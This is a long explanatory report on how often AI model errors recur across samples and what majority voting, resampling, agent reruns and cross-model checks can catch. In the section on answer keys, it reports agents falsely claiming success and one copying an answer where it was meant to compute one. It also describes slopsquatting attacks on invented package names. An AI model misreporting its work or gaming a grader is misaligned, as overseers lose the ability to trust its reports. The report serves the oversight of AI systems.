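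The researchers then compared the results with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed more with their own earlier output also reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical knowledge. This is a reason against choosing a model because it reliably approves its own work.

A model's consistency is weaker evidence about any particular output than about the model as a whole. Consistency predicted error rates across models, but a model's consistency on one medical concept didn't predict how often it made mistakes on that concept. The comparison across models covered only ten, so a few unusual ones could have a large influence on the result. The link also became much weaker without one of the twelve tests, which measured whether a model would accept a correct answer supported by incomplete reasoning. Some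 models may tend to say yes, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate that tendency from consistency.

### Newer models and easier questions

GPQA was hard for most of the models in these voting studies. Results look much better where a model is usually right. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five samples on each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. It corrected 18 of about 28 errors in the first samples and introduced no new ones.

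Nearly two thirds of GPT-5's first-sample errors on this test disappeared in the vote, which doesn't fit Ku's description of leading models' errors as deterministic and resistant to sampling. All five GPT-5 samples agreed on about 93% of the questions, and this agreement was very good evidence of a correct answer. Only about ten errors remained after voting, so at most around 1% of the unanimous answers can have been wrong.

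*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) covers the most recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It tested them on finance questions, many from professional exams, and measured how consistent their answers were across changed versions of a question, for example with reordered options or in another language. This is a harder test than drawing fresh samples on the same input. A score of 1 meant that every version got the same answer. The answer was wrong about 6% of the time when the score was at least 0.8, and about 34% of the time when it was lower.

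Consistency was therefore a strong signal, but the high-consistency group still contained 60% of the errors because it made up about 90% of the answers. Accepting only the answers in that group would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Newer models can also give the same wrong answer in every sample. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests how well models apply written rules, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrongly judged the same person ineligible in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 was right in all three. This is a single case, but it shows why three matching answers from one model shouldn't settle a question.

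None of these studies includes the models released in autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Bahuguna tried to add three models trained to reason at length, but could not get comparable results on a small budget. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the GPT-4.1 data came from coursework that didn't record the exact model version or when each run took place. The exact error rates are therefore unlikely to apply to current research agents, but the mathematical point applies to any model whose most common answer to a question is wrong.

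### What an overseer can do with agreement

Disagreement between samples is a good reason to check an answer. In the finance study, the low-consistency group made up about 10% of the answers and contained 40% of the errors. Checking that group would find about four times as many errors as checking the same number of answers chosen at random. But about two thirds of the group's answers were right, so disagreement doesn't justify rejecting an answer without reading it.

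The minority answer may also be right. In a small experiment, Ku used official explanations of test answers to train a seven-billion-parameter model to score the quality of its own reasoning. On 77 questions, voting among five samples gave an accuracy of 55.8%, while choosing the sample with the best-scored reasoning gave 63.6%. On the nine questions where choosing by score gave the right answer and voting did not, only one or two of the five samples were correct. When samples disagree, an overseer should therefore read the reasoning on both sides before siding with the majority.

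Agreement doesn't justify skipping a check in the same way. If the overseer in the finance study had checked only the inconsistent answers, it would have missed the other 60% of the errors, and drawing more samples would have removed few of them. The overseer also has to check a random selection of the answers on which the samples agree, to estimate how often such answers are wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring this on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on consistency in a new field.

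Checking as few as 100 randomly chosen high-agreement answers can be useful. If none are wrong, the error rate among all such answers is probably below 3%, since a higher rate would produce no errors in a sample of that size less than 5% of the time. But the estimate applies only to the same model on the same kind of task. At most about 1% of GPT-5's unanimous answers were wrong on the law school questions, while nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong on graduate-level science.

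For research, someone also has to decide what the samples vote on. Wang and colleagues designed their method for questions with a fixed set of answers, so a long analysis would need a separate vote on each important choice, just as it needs separate comparisons. If the samples voted on which statistical test to use, a statistician would still have to check the winning choice.

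## How much of current models' error returns in every sample

The first section's case against resampling depends on honest mistakes often returning in the next sample. The voting studies gave mixed evidence for this. Voting removed most of GPT-5's errors on law school questions but left many of GPT-4.1's errors on graduate-level science. Several studies from 2026 measure recurrence more directly, on both short questions and long agent tasks. Their results seem at first to contradict each other, largely because they count errors in different units.

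### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 samples on each task and split a model's average error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the right answer. Variance is the scatter of individual outputs around that average. The paper's main measure is the share of error that comes from variance, which runs from 0 (every sample gives the same output) to 1 (the errors cancel out on average).

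Their coding test gives the simplest case. It uses 500 real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, and each problem comes with several unit tests that the repaired program should pass. If a model's programs fail a test with probability *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1−*p*), which add up to *p*. Over many tests, the variance share is

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[p]} = 1 - \frac{E[p^2]}{\mu} = (1-\rho)(1-\mu)$$

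As explained in the section on stochastic and systematic errors, the fraction $E[p^2]/\mu$ is the chance of a second failure after a first one. So for pass-or-fail tests, the variance share is the chance that a fresh run passes a test that the first run failed. A share of 0.3 would mean that a replacement program passes 30% of the tests that the original failed. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether future AI failures will look more like accidents or like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but we can also use their measure to estimate how often a replacement will succeed where the original failed.

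The experiments tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. Besides the coding problems, the models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU and questions about their own attitudes to safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every new sample.

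The GPQA and MMLU samples differ in their prompts as well as in the model's random sampling. The model answered each question three times after each of ten different sets of worked examples. If a model always errs after one set and never after another, the method counts that difference as variance, although resampling with either set would change nothing. The variance share on these questions can therefore overstate, but not understate, what resampling would fix. On the coding and safety tests, the prompt stayed the same.

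### Longer reasoning, more varied errors

The paper's most consistent result is that, for every model tested, the variance share was higher on questions the model reasoned about for longer. On the coding problems, the share rose with the number of actions. o3-mini's share on those problems started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

Accuracy fell over the same range, so the questions with long reasoning had both more errors and more varied ones. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to 5 of 100 easy questions, and is wrong half the time on each of 100 hard ones. The hard group has ten times as many errors, but a fresh sample would correct half of those and none of the easy group's. An overseer who sees a quick answer therefore has good reason to expect it to be right, but less reason to expect a second sample to help if it's wrong.

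Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain the whole pattern. To test this, Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at their median reasoning length. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share than the shorter half, with similar average accuracy.

A critic pointed out that this still doesn't rule out an effect of the question. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the four options, while a long one can make a plausible case for several. Long answers would then vary more whichever model wrote them. The comparison shows that longer attempts vary more, but not that making a model reason longer would make its errors less stable. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets directly, performance improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

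Another critic called the result obvious, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes. But more mistakes don't necessarily increase the variance share. If a question is so hard that the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the share is zero.

The evidence on model size is less clear. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share, which fits the finding in *Too Consistent to Detect* that varying errors disappear faster than repeated ones as models grow. On the hardest group of questions, the share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3's share did not rise on hard questions. Reasoning length predicted the variance share much better than size did.

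In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to copy, step by step, an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million weights, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. These networks only predicted the next step of one algorithm, so they are weak evidence about research agents.

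### A share is not an amount

The sharpest criticism of the paper was that the variance share doesn't measure how much error a model makes. One critic imagined a very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its total error is tiny, but nearly all of it is variance. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question has a variance share of zero.

One of the researchers replied that the share was meant to describe what errors are like when they occur, regardless of how many there are. Hägele and colleagues changed "incoherence" to "error incoherence" in their blog post to make this explicit. They also now describe the relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, after critics complained that the original post overemphasized the cases where larger models did worse. The researchers conceded that parts of the post had overstated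 the results' implications for future AI, but stood by the finding on length.

When resampling uses a perfect check and one replacement, the remaining error rate on pass-or-fail work is the original error rate times one minus the variance share. A model with a 1% error rate and a share of 0.9 would end up at 0.1%. A model with a 40% error rate and a share of 0.5 would end up at 20%, even though resampling removes far more errors from it.

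### Averaging 320 samples

Hägele and colleagues also directly tested the effect of combining samples. They drew 320 answers from o4-mini on every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They then averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32 samples and compared ten separate groups of the same size.

Variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of samples in a group, and bias stayed the same. Statistical theory predicts both results, so the experiment mainly confirms that the samples behave like independent draws. Averaging 32 samples removes 97% of the variance. If variance made up 60% of the original error, the total would fall by 58%. About 95% of the remaining error would be bias, so more samples would make almost no further difference.

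A model can be biased in this sense even when its most common answer is right. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question, its average output is some distance from the right answer, and averaging more samples doesn't change that distance. A majority vote over many samples would still get the question right almost every time. Voting can therefore produce the gains described in the previous section even though the bias stays the same.

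According to the paper's introduction, resampling often fixes inconsistent failures. The paper adds that this is harder for agents, because they can't undo many of their actions and so may be unable to return to the state where a fresh attempt would start.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Althoubi studied recurrence by asking how often two wrong answers match. Reasoning models usually also differ from models that don't reason in training data and size, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning causes a difference between them. Qwen3 avoids this problem because its reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights.

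Althoubi used this switch on Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights, and added four other open models for comparison. Each of the eight set-ups answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples, half of them from the two Qwen3 models. Three of the five problem sets were open-answer mathematics, and the other two, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, were multiple-choice.

As mentioned earlier, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right. Here are four of the ten comparisons:

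| Problem set and model size | Wrong answers match, reasoning off | Wrong answers match, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8 billion | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| AIME, 32 billion | 0.10 | 0.19 | 79% | 14% |
| GPQA Diamond, 8 billion | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32 billion | 0.59 | 0.77 | 19% | 11% |

Averaged over all ten, the share of mostly wrong problems fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. The improvement was only about 1.4-fold on GPQA Diamond but reached 6.5-fold on competition mathematics.

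Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on when Althoubi compared only problems where the model made at least two errors both with reasoning and without it. This held in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems, with a median increase of 0.12; the tenth comparison had too few. Althoubi ran this check because the rise in matching answers could come from a change in which problems the model gets wrong. With reasoning on, the smaller model made at least two errors on only 25 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, compared with 117 with reasoning off, and those 25 may be unusual.

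The evidence for a general effect is good but weaker than the ten-out-of-ten result suggests. All ten comparisons come from two closely related models, and in four comparisons the uncertainty range for the difference includes zero. The four other models fit the pattern completely on MATH-500 and mostly on the multiple-choice sets, where one Gemma model without reasoning training had more matching errors than some reasoning models.

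Reasoning also made agreement slightly less informative. On the four problem sets other than MATH-500, agreement between the smaller model's samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87 with reasoning off and 0.81 with it on. The larger model's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.83. An overseer would still do much better with reasoning on, because it prevents so many errors.

When only a minority of a model's samples were right, the right answer still won the vote 14.4% of the time for models without reasoning and 9.8% for models with it. We would expect the lower rate if reasoning models' wrong answers agree with each other more often, but the difference could easily be chance. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence didn't beat a plain vote by a statistically significant margin in any of 280 combinations of method, model and problem set.

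### How errors can vary more and match more

One study finds that errors vary more as reasoning gets longer, and the other finds that wrong answers match more often when reasoning is on. Both can be true because the first study's variance share includes differences between right and wrong answers, while the second's collision index compares only wrong answers with one another.

If a model is right half the time on a question and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its collision index is 1, the highest possible. Under the Brier score, error is the squared distance from the right answer, with the right answer written as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). Each wrong answer has an error of 2, and half the answers are wrong, so the average error is 1. The model's average output is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from the right answer is 0.5, which is the squared bias. The remaining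 0.5 is variance, so the model's variance share is half.

In general, if a model gives one answer per sample, is wrong with probability *p*, and has a collision index of *C* on the question, its variance share is

$$1 - \frac{p(1+C)}{2}$$

This formula explains how reasoning could push both measures up. If wrong answers match more often, *C* rises and the variance share falls. If the model is wrong less often, *p* falls and the variance share rises. The last two rows of this table use invented figures for a hard question:

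| Case | *p* | *C* | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistical test | 0.95 | 1 | 5% |
| Right half the time, one wrong answer | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Dropped row | 0.05 | 1 | 95% |
| Hard question, reasoning off | 0.8 | 0.4 | 44% |
| Hard question, reasoning on | 0.4 | 0.6 | 68% |

In the invented case, reasoning raises both the collision index and the variance share. Replacement works better with reasoning on, because a fresh sample is right 60% of the time instead of 20%. Comparing one wrong answer with one fresh sample also works better, because the fresh sample repeats the mistake 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), down from 32%. If reasoning had lowered *p* only to 0.7, the repeat rate would have risen to 42%.

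The two studies also make different comparisons. Althoubi turned reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer reasoning by models that were already reasoning. Althoubi cites an experiment in which Ghosal and colleagues forced a reasoning model to continue past its normal stopping point, and its answers became more varied and less accurate. Moderate reasoning may therefore make a model's answers vary less, but too much may make them vary more again.

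### Agents that repeat a long task

Short questions are a poor guide to agents, which may take dozens of actions on one task. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that scripts grade against experts' reference results. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so the failure correlation is

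$$\rho = \frac{0.143}{0.143 + 0.040} \approx 0.78$$

The formula for the chance that a second run fails after a first failure, μ + ρ(1−μ), assumes that every run is either right or wrong, so with partial credit it gives only a rough figure. Runs passed 19.3% of the time, so μ is about 0.807. With ρ at 0.78, the chance of a second failure is 0.807 + 0.78 × 0.193, or about 96%.

Counting passes gives nearly the same answer without the formula. Of the 87 tasks, 12 passed in all five runs, 12 passed in some of them, and 63 never passed. The chance that a task that fails once will fail again when rerun is between 95% and 97%, depending on how the passes are spread across the 12 tasks with mixed results. Even with a perfect check, replacing each failed run once would turn only about one in 20 to one in 30 of them into a pass.

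Much of this recurrence comes from the benchmark's difficulty. Sonnet 4.6 fails most runs, so a second run would still fail 81% of the time if ρ were zero.

Estimates from five runs are also unstable. In the first five runs, 25% of the 87 tasks moved between the pass, partial and fail bands. Sediqin and colleagues then ran 50 of the same tasks five more times with the same settings, and 23 of them (46%) moved. If those 50 were a random selection, about 13 of them would have moved the first time. The true chance of a second failure may therefore be lower than 95%.

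Other agents repeat their failures less often, at least on easier tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested an agent based on GPT-5 on OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks on a desktop computer. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, gave 15 models an hour for each of 85 tasks that involved repairing or completing scientific software, such as simulations of oceans and plasmas. Among the 14 models with at least three valid attempts on every task, 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. OpenAI's Astra had mixed results on only 8 of the 85 tasks.

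The last column here is a calculation from the published figures, as are Astra's shares of tasks that it always or never solved:

| Agent and source | Runs per task | Always succeeds | Sometimes | Never | Second run fails after a failed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Sediqin and colleagues) | 5 | 14% | 14% | 72% | 95–97% |
| Astra (Geng and colleagues) | 3 | about 58% | 9% | about 33% | about 90% |
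| GPT-5 agent (Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues) | 10 | 36% | 42% | 22% | at least about 70% |

The rows support the premise that failures often return. Astra is the clearest example, because it succeeds on most of its tasks but would still fail again about nine times in ten after a failure. However, Geng and colleagues chose these 85 tasks partly because another model had trouble with them, which probably raises the proportion that no fresh attempt will solve. The rows also can't be used to rank the agents, because the tasks differ and more runs give a task more chances to show a mixed result.

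Results for newer models are similar. Sediqin and colleagues also analysed five runs per task by five models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Depending on the model, between 27% and 42% of tasks had mixed results, meaning that the model passed them in some runs and failed them in others. Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of those in at least one other run. At most 28 of its tasks had mixed results, so at most 7 of the 23 tasks it failed on its first run could be among them. It therefore failed at least 16 of those 23 in all five runs.

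### Variation that doesn't come from the model

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller agents at temperature zero on servers set to be deterministic, so that the same input would always produce the same output. The agents' results still differed between runs. OpenCUA, for example, succeeded in 25.9% of runs but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs. Something in the computer environment must have changed each time. An overseer who resamples from a frozen copy of the environment would therefore see less variation than these studies report, and fewer failures would disappear by chance.

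The wording of the task mattered too. Rewriting the OSWorld instructions to state the success criteria raised the GPT-5 agent's success rate from 57.6% to 68.1%. Giving it up to five retries with the original instructions, and telling it only that its attempt had failed, raised the rate to 64.5%. The Kimi 2.5 agent did better with retries, reaching 62.3%, than with clearer instructions, which got it to 55.5%. The rewritten instructions drew on the scripts that graded the tasks, so they may have been clearer than any real user's.

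A time limit can also make a failure recur. In the study by Geng and colleagues, one Qwen model reached its one-hour limit on 37% of its attempts. Another attempt with the same limit may well time out too, while a longer limit might let the first one finish.

### Counting steps or counting tasks

Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more between samples on longer tasks, while the agent studies found that most failures on long tasks recur when the task is resampled. The results may differ because the studies define errors differently.

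The same slips can look almost entirely stochastic or almost entirely recurrent, depending on whether each step or the whole task is scored. In the earlier example of fifty steps with a 5% chance of a slip at each, scoring each step separately gives a variance share of 95%, because a fresh attempt at a failed step nearly always succeeds. Scoring the whole task gives a share of only 8%, because 92% of attempts contain a slip.

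Hägele and colleagues score each unit test separately in their coding results, which is closer to the first way of counting, while the agent studies mostly count whole tasks. An overseer who replaces whole outputs would get the low success rate of the second way, but one who can check and redraw each step would get the high rate of the first. Consistent with this, GPT-6 Astra completed arithmetic chains when it could retry each short stretch after a failed check.

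But scattered slips may not explain the tasks that agents never solve. One obstacle might instead stop every attempt at a task, in which case redrawing single steps wouldn't help either. We can't tell which from pass-or-fail records. Sediqin and colleagues found that on the median task, Sonnet 4.6's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.007 across runs. Of the 36 tasks on which it first earned partial credit, 27 stayed in a single band through all five repeats. This hints at a shared obstacle, since scattered slips would probably move the scores more, though two runs can earn the same partial score for different reasons.

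Geng and colleagues found a clearer case of the same mistake returning. Nine failed attempts across three tasks all contained the same wrong edit to the software. In their review of failed attempts by Fable and Astra, the most common problem was code that looked reasonable but followed a different numerical rule from the one the original scientists used. A model that prefers the more common rule will probably choose it again in the next sample.

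### What answer keys leave out

All these studies need a known result to count errors against. Hägele and colleagues say this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could still measure how much the answers differed in meaning, but not bias, because nothing defined the right answer.

In most research, too, variation between samples isn't necessarily error, because two good studies of the same question may use different data and methods. Geng and colleagues note that even where a reference exists, a legitimate alternative may differ from it. They describe their own tasks as software work rather than open-ended discovery.

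Answer keys also miss faults in work that passes. Sediqin and colleagues re-examined 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam by five agents. They checked whether the grader would confirm the result, whether the agent had really computed it, whether its report was truthful, and whether the result held up over five runs. Only 19 passed all four checks. In one of the passes that failed these checks, GPT-5.6 Sol copied an answer from the instructions, although the task required it to work the answer out. In research without a grading script, an overseer would depend even more on the agent's own report. Sonnet 4.6 made confirmed false claims of success on 55 of 97 tasks, though the newer Sonnet 5.5 did so on 4.

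Models may make more systematic errors in research than on benchmarks. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behavior and its training goal, and the gap between that goal and what people wanted. They think the second gap was small on their tasks, which had clear targets, but worry that it would dominate where the goal is poorly specified. Good research is hard to specify. A model rewarded in training for convincing reports might leave out the same awkward caveat every time, and a benchmark with a fixed answer would not count the omission. But research projects are also long, which gives random errors many chances to occur, so a typical report may well contain both kinds of error.

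Without an answer key, experts could still measure how often errors recur by comparing two independent reports on each of many research questions. They would list the mistakes in the first report and check whether each one appears in the second. If they found 100 mistakes in the first reports and 60 of them returned, the recurrence rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This rate would cover only errors that a careful reader can recognise.

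## Why mistakes recur and which checks expose them

Drawing another sample changes only the random numbers. The instructions, the model's weights, the habits that training rewarded and the check all stay the same, so a mistake that comes from any of them will probably recur. To find the source, an overseer has to change one of them and keep the rest fixed.

Testing whether a prompt's wording causes a mistake takes more than one run with each wording. A mistake that appears in 60% of samples has a 40% chance of being absent from a single run with new wording, even if the wording has no effect. If the mistake appears in all ten runs with the old wording and in none of ten with the new, chance is a very poor explanation.

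### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers often install *packages*, ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. AI models sometimes recommend a package that nobody has published. The installation then fails, or an attacker registers the missing name and publishes malicious code under it, which is called slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who had collected 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In the original study, about 5% of the package names that commercial models mentioned were invented, compared with 22% for open models. Spracklen's team also took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in no runs in 39%.

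Few names fell in between. About 15% came back two to nine times, and 3% came back once. On average, the next sample would repeat an invented name about half the time, but that average describes hardly any of the names. For most of them, a replacement either nearly always removes the name or nearly always repeats it. (Removing it isn't the same as fixing the code, since the new sample may contain a different invention, which this test didn't count.)

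Churilov ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages these models mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the better commercial models of 2024. Churilov drew only one sample per prompt, so these data cannot show whether newer models still repeat 43% of their invented packages every time.

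Resampling is a poor way to check whether a package exists. Suppose 4% of the package names a model recommends are invented, and that 43% of the invented names and 60% of the real ones (the 60% is a made-up figure) reappear in all ten of ten fresh samples. If a name reappears in all ten, the chance that it is invented falls only from 4% to 2.9%. The samples show how often the model writes a name, and it can write both popular packages and stable inventions very often. A single registry lookup answers the question because the listing doesn't depend on the model.

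The lookup shows only whether a name is registered, though. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a test in which the researcher Bar Lanyado registered a name that models kept inventing and published a harmless package under it. People downloaded it 30,000 times in three months. Once the name was registered, a lookup would have found it, even though the models had made it up. Such registrations are still rare. Of 2,282 names invented by models in Churilov's study, people registered 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malware.

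### When the prompt contains the mistake

The models in those studies mostly invented package names that the user hadn't mentioned. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls these natural hallucinations and distinguishes them from induced ones, where the user asks for a package that doesn't exist.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested mistakes induced by the request. They wrote 270 impossible programming requests and gave them to 17 open-weight models with up to 671 billion weights. One request mentioned a deadline and asked for help loading settings with the npm package dotenv-vault-lite, which does not exist. Sixteen of the 17 models wrote code for it anyway. The largest model also included an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

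Fresh samples would probably have repeated the same mistakes, and switching to another of these models would have helped in only one case. It does help to remove the false premise, for example by asking how to load settings from a file without naming a package. Dasu and colleagues included 91 control requests that differed from the impossible ones by a small edit, such as replacing the fictional package with a real one, and the models answered 95% of those correctly.

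Across all the impossible requests, the models wrote baseless code 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. They were much better at spotting requests that looked odd. They caught 86% of misspelled package names but wrote code for 94% of fictional npm packages with correctly spelled names. Differences between requests accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models, even though the models ranged from very weak to fairly strong.

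The style of a request may matter too. Models went along with 64% of impossible requests that asked for an example for internal documentation, but with only 43% or 44% of those that sounded like a learner's or a casual question. Each task appeared in only one style, so some of the gap may come from the tasks, which weakens the evidence for rewording. The gap's margin of error also runs from 8 to 34 points. A better test would put the same task in every style, much as Ding shuffled the order of answer options for the same question.

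Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, compared changing how a model chooses its tokens with changing the information it works from. They tested eight small open models with prompts that contained invented package names, which raised the share of nonexistent packages in the answers by up to 45 percentage points. Supplying facts from the package registry, or having the model criticise and revise its own answer, worked better than any of the five methods that changed only token choice. On ordinary prompts, the registry facts reduced invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language, so correct information in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

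### Testing an explanation on sibling tasks

Often nobody knows which part of a task causes a mistake. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but never saves the required report. The spreadsheet may have confused the agent, or the agent may tend to stop once it has an answer. Running the same task twenty times can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that the report will be missing again.

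*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) automates a test for this. The system reads the record of a failed run and proposes an explanation, including the condition that triggered the mistake. It then builds *sibling tasks*, which keep that condition but change the subject, data or file format. For the missing report, a sibling might be to query a database and save the result in another format. The same agent attempts each sibling, and an AI judge decides whether it has made the same mistake.

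An explanation needs at least three siblings for a verdict. If the mistake returns in at least two thirds of them, Huang and colleagues attribute it to the agent's behaviour. If it returns in none, they call it specific to the task, and anything in between counts as weak. They tested 119 explanations this way, and 94 of them had enough siblings:

| Result | Number of explanations | Share of the 94 |
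|---|---|---|
| Returned in no sibling | 48 | 51% |
| Returned in some siblings | 26 | 28% |
| Returned in at least two thirds | 20 | 21% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations described a mistake that the agent reliably repeated on new tasks. The other mistakes may have come from quirks of the original tasks, or their explanations may have been wrong. If an explanation was wrong, the new tasks kept the wrong condition and dropped the real cause.

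The test can also misclassify a moderately common error as systematic. A sibling counts as a recurrence if the mistake appears in any of the agent's attempts at it, and the standard search uses three attempts. A mistake with a one-in-three chance of appearing in each attempt would show up in 70% of siblings and meet the two-thirds rule for three siblings about 79% of the time. Resampling measures how often a mistake appears on one task, and siblings show how widely it spreads to others. An overseer who wants both should report the mistake's rate for each sibling.

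### What a model has learned

A mistake that survives every change to the prompt probably comes from the weights. Churilov suggests two ways training could lead a model to invent a package name. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a real package by an informal name, which the model learns as the official one. Or the model may apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. Churilov didn't test either explanation, but both fit names that recur every time, since the model would have learned them instead of guessing them.

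Later training can also narrow the range of a model's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Wu and others in which a model's code varied less than the code in its training data. Raising the temperature or changing the prompt did not restore the variety, and the problem was worse in models trained on human feedback. An overseer therefore can't rely on a higher temperature to produce approaches that training has made very unlikely.

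Checking with a second model would expose most of the unusual package names that the first model invents, but the second model might well invent the ones that users see most often too. In the original study, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one model. Churilov found that all five newer models had invented 104 of the 2,282 names, or fewer than 5%. But those 104 names accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 times (42%) that a model mentioned a nonexistent package.

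(The five models didn't necessarily invent a shared name in response to the same prompt. If a second model answers the same question, the overlap could be smaller than 42%.)

### How independent other models are

Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes much more broadly. They took the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and, for each pair of models, looked at the questions both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, the pairs agreed 60% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

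Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more of their wrong answers. Pairs of more accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and design. Two models with no publicly known connection, made by different companies, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models using a measure that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. The correction for chance matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Even after this correction, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger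 in instruction-tuned models. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Faulty answer keys could explain some of the trend. If the key is wrong, good models will all give the true answer, and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors would come from the key. Neither set of results measures the size of this effect, so the trend is good evidence that accurate models aren't independent, but weaker evidence of how many misconceptions they share.

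Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a vote among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which one. An older test, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and on some of them every model gave the same wrong answer.

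### Independent programmers, shared failures

Programs written by different people can also fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicted that programs from separate teams would fail together more often than chance if some inputs were harder than others. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

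Students at two universities wrote the programs from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each first passed 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

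Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. Even so, eight programs failed at once on some inputs. If all 27 had failed independently on 1% of the inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would still have been only about 1 in 5,000.

Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Their conclusion applied only to this one program, and supporters of majority voting among programs disputed it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some critics of misstating what they had done. The programs could fail on the same input in different ways, since one wrong value among 241 counted as a failure. But when the researchers asked the students which parts had given them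 the most trouble, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

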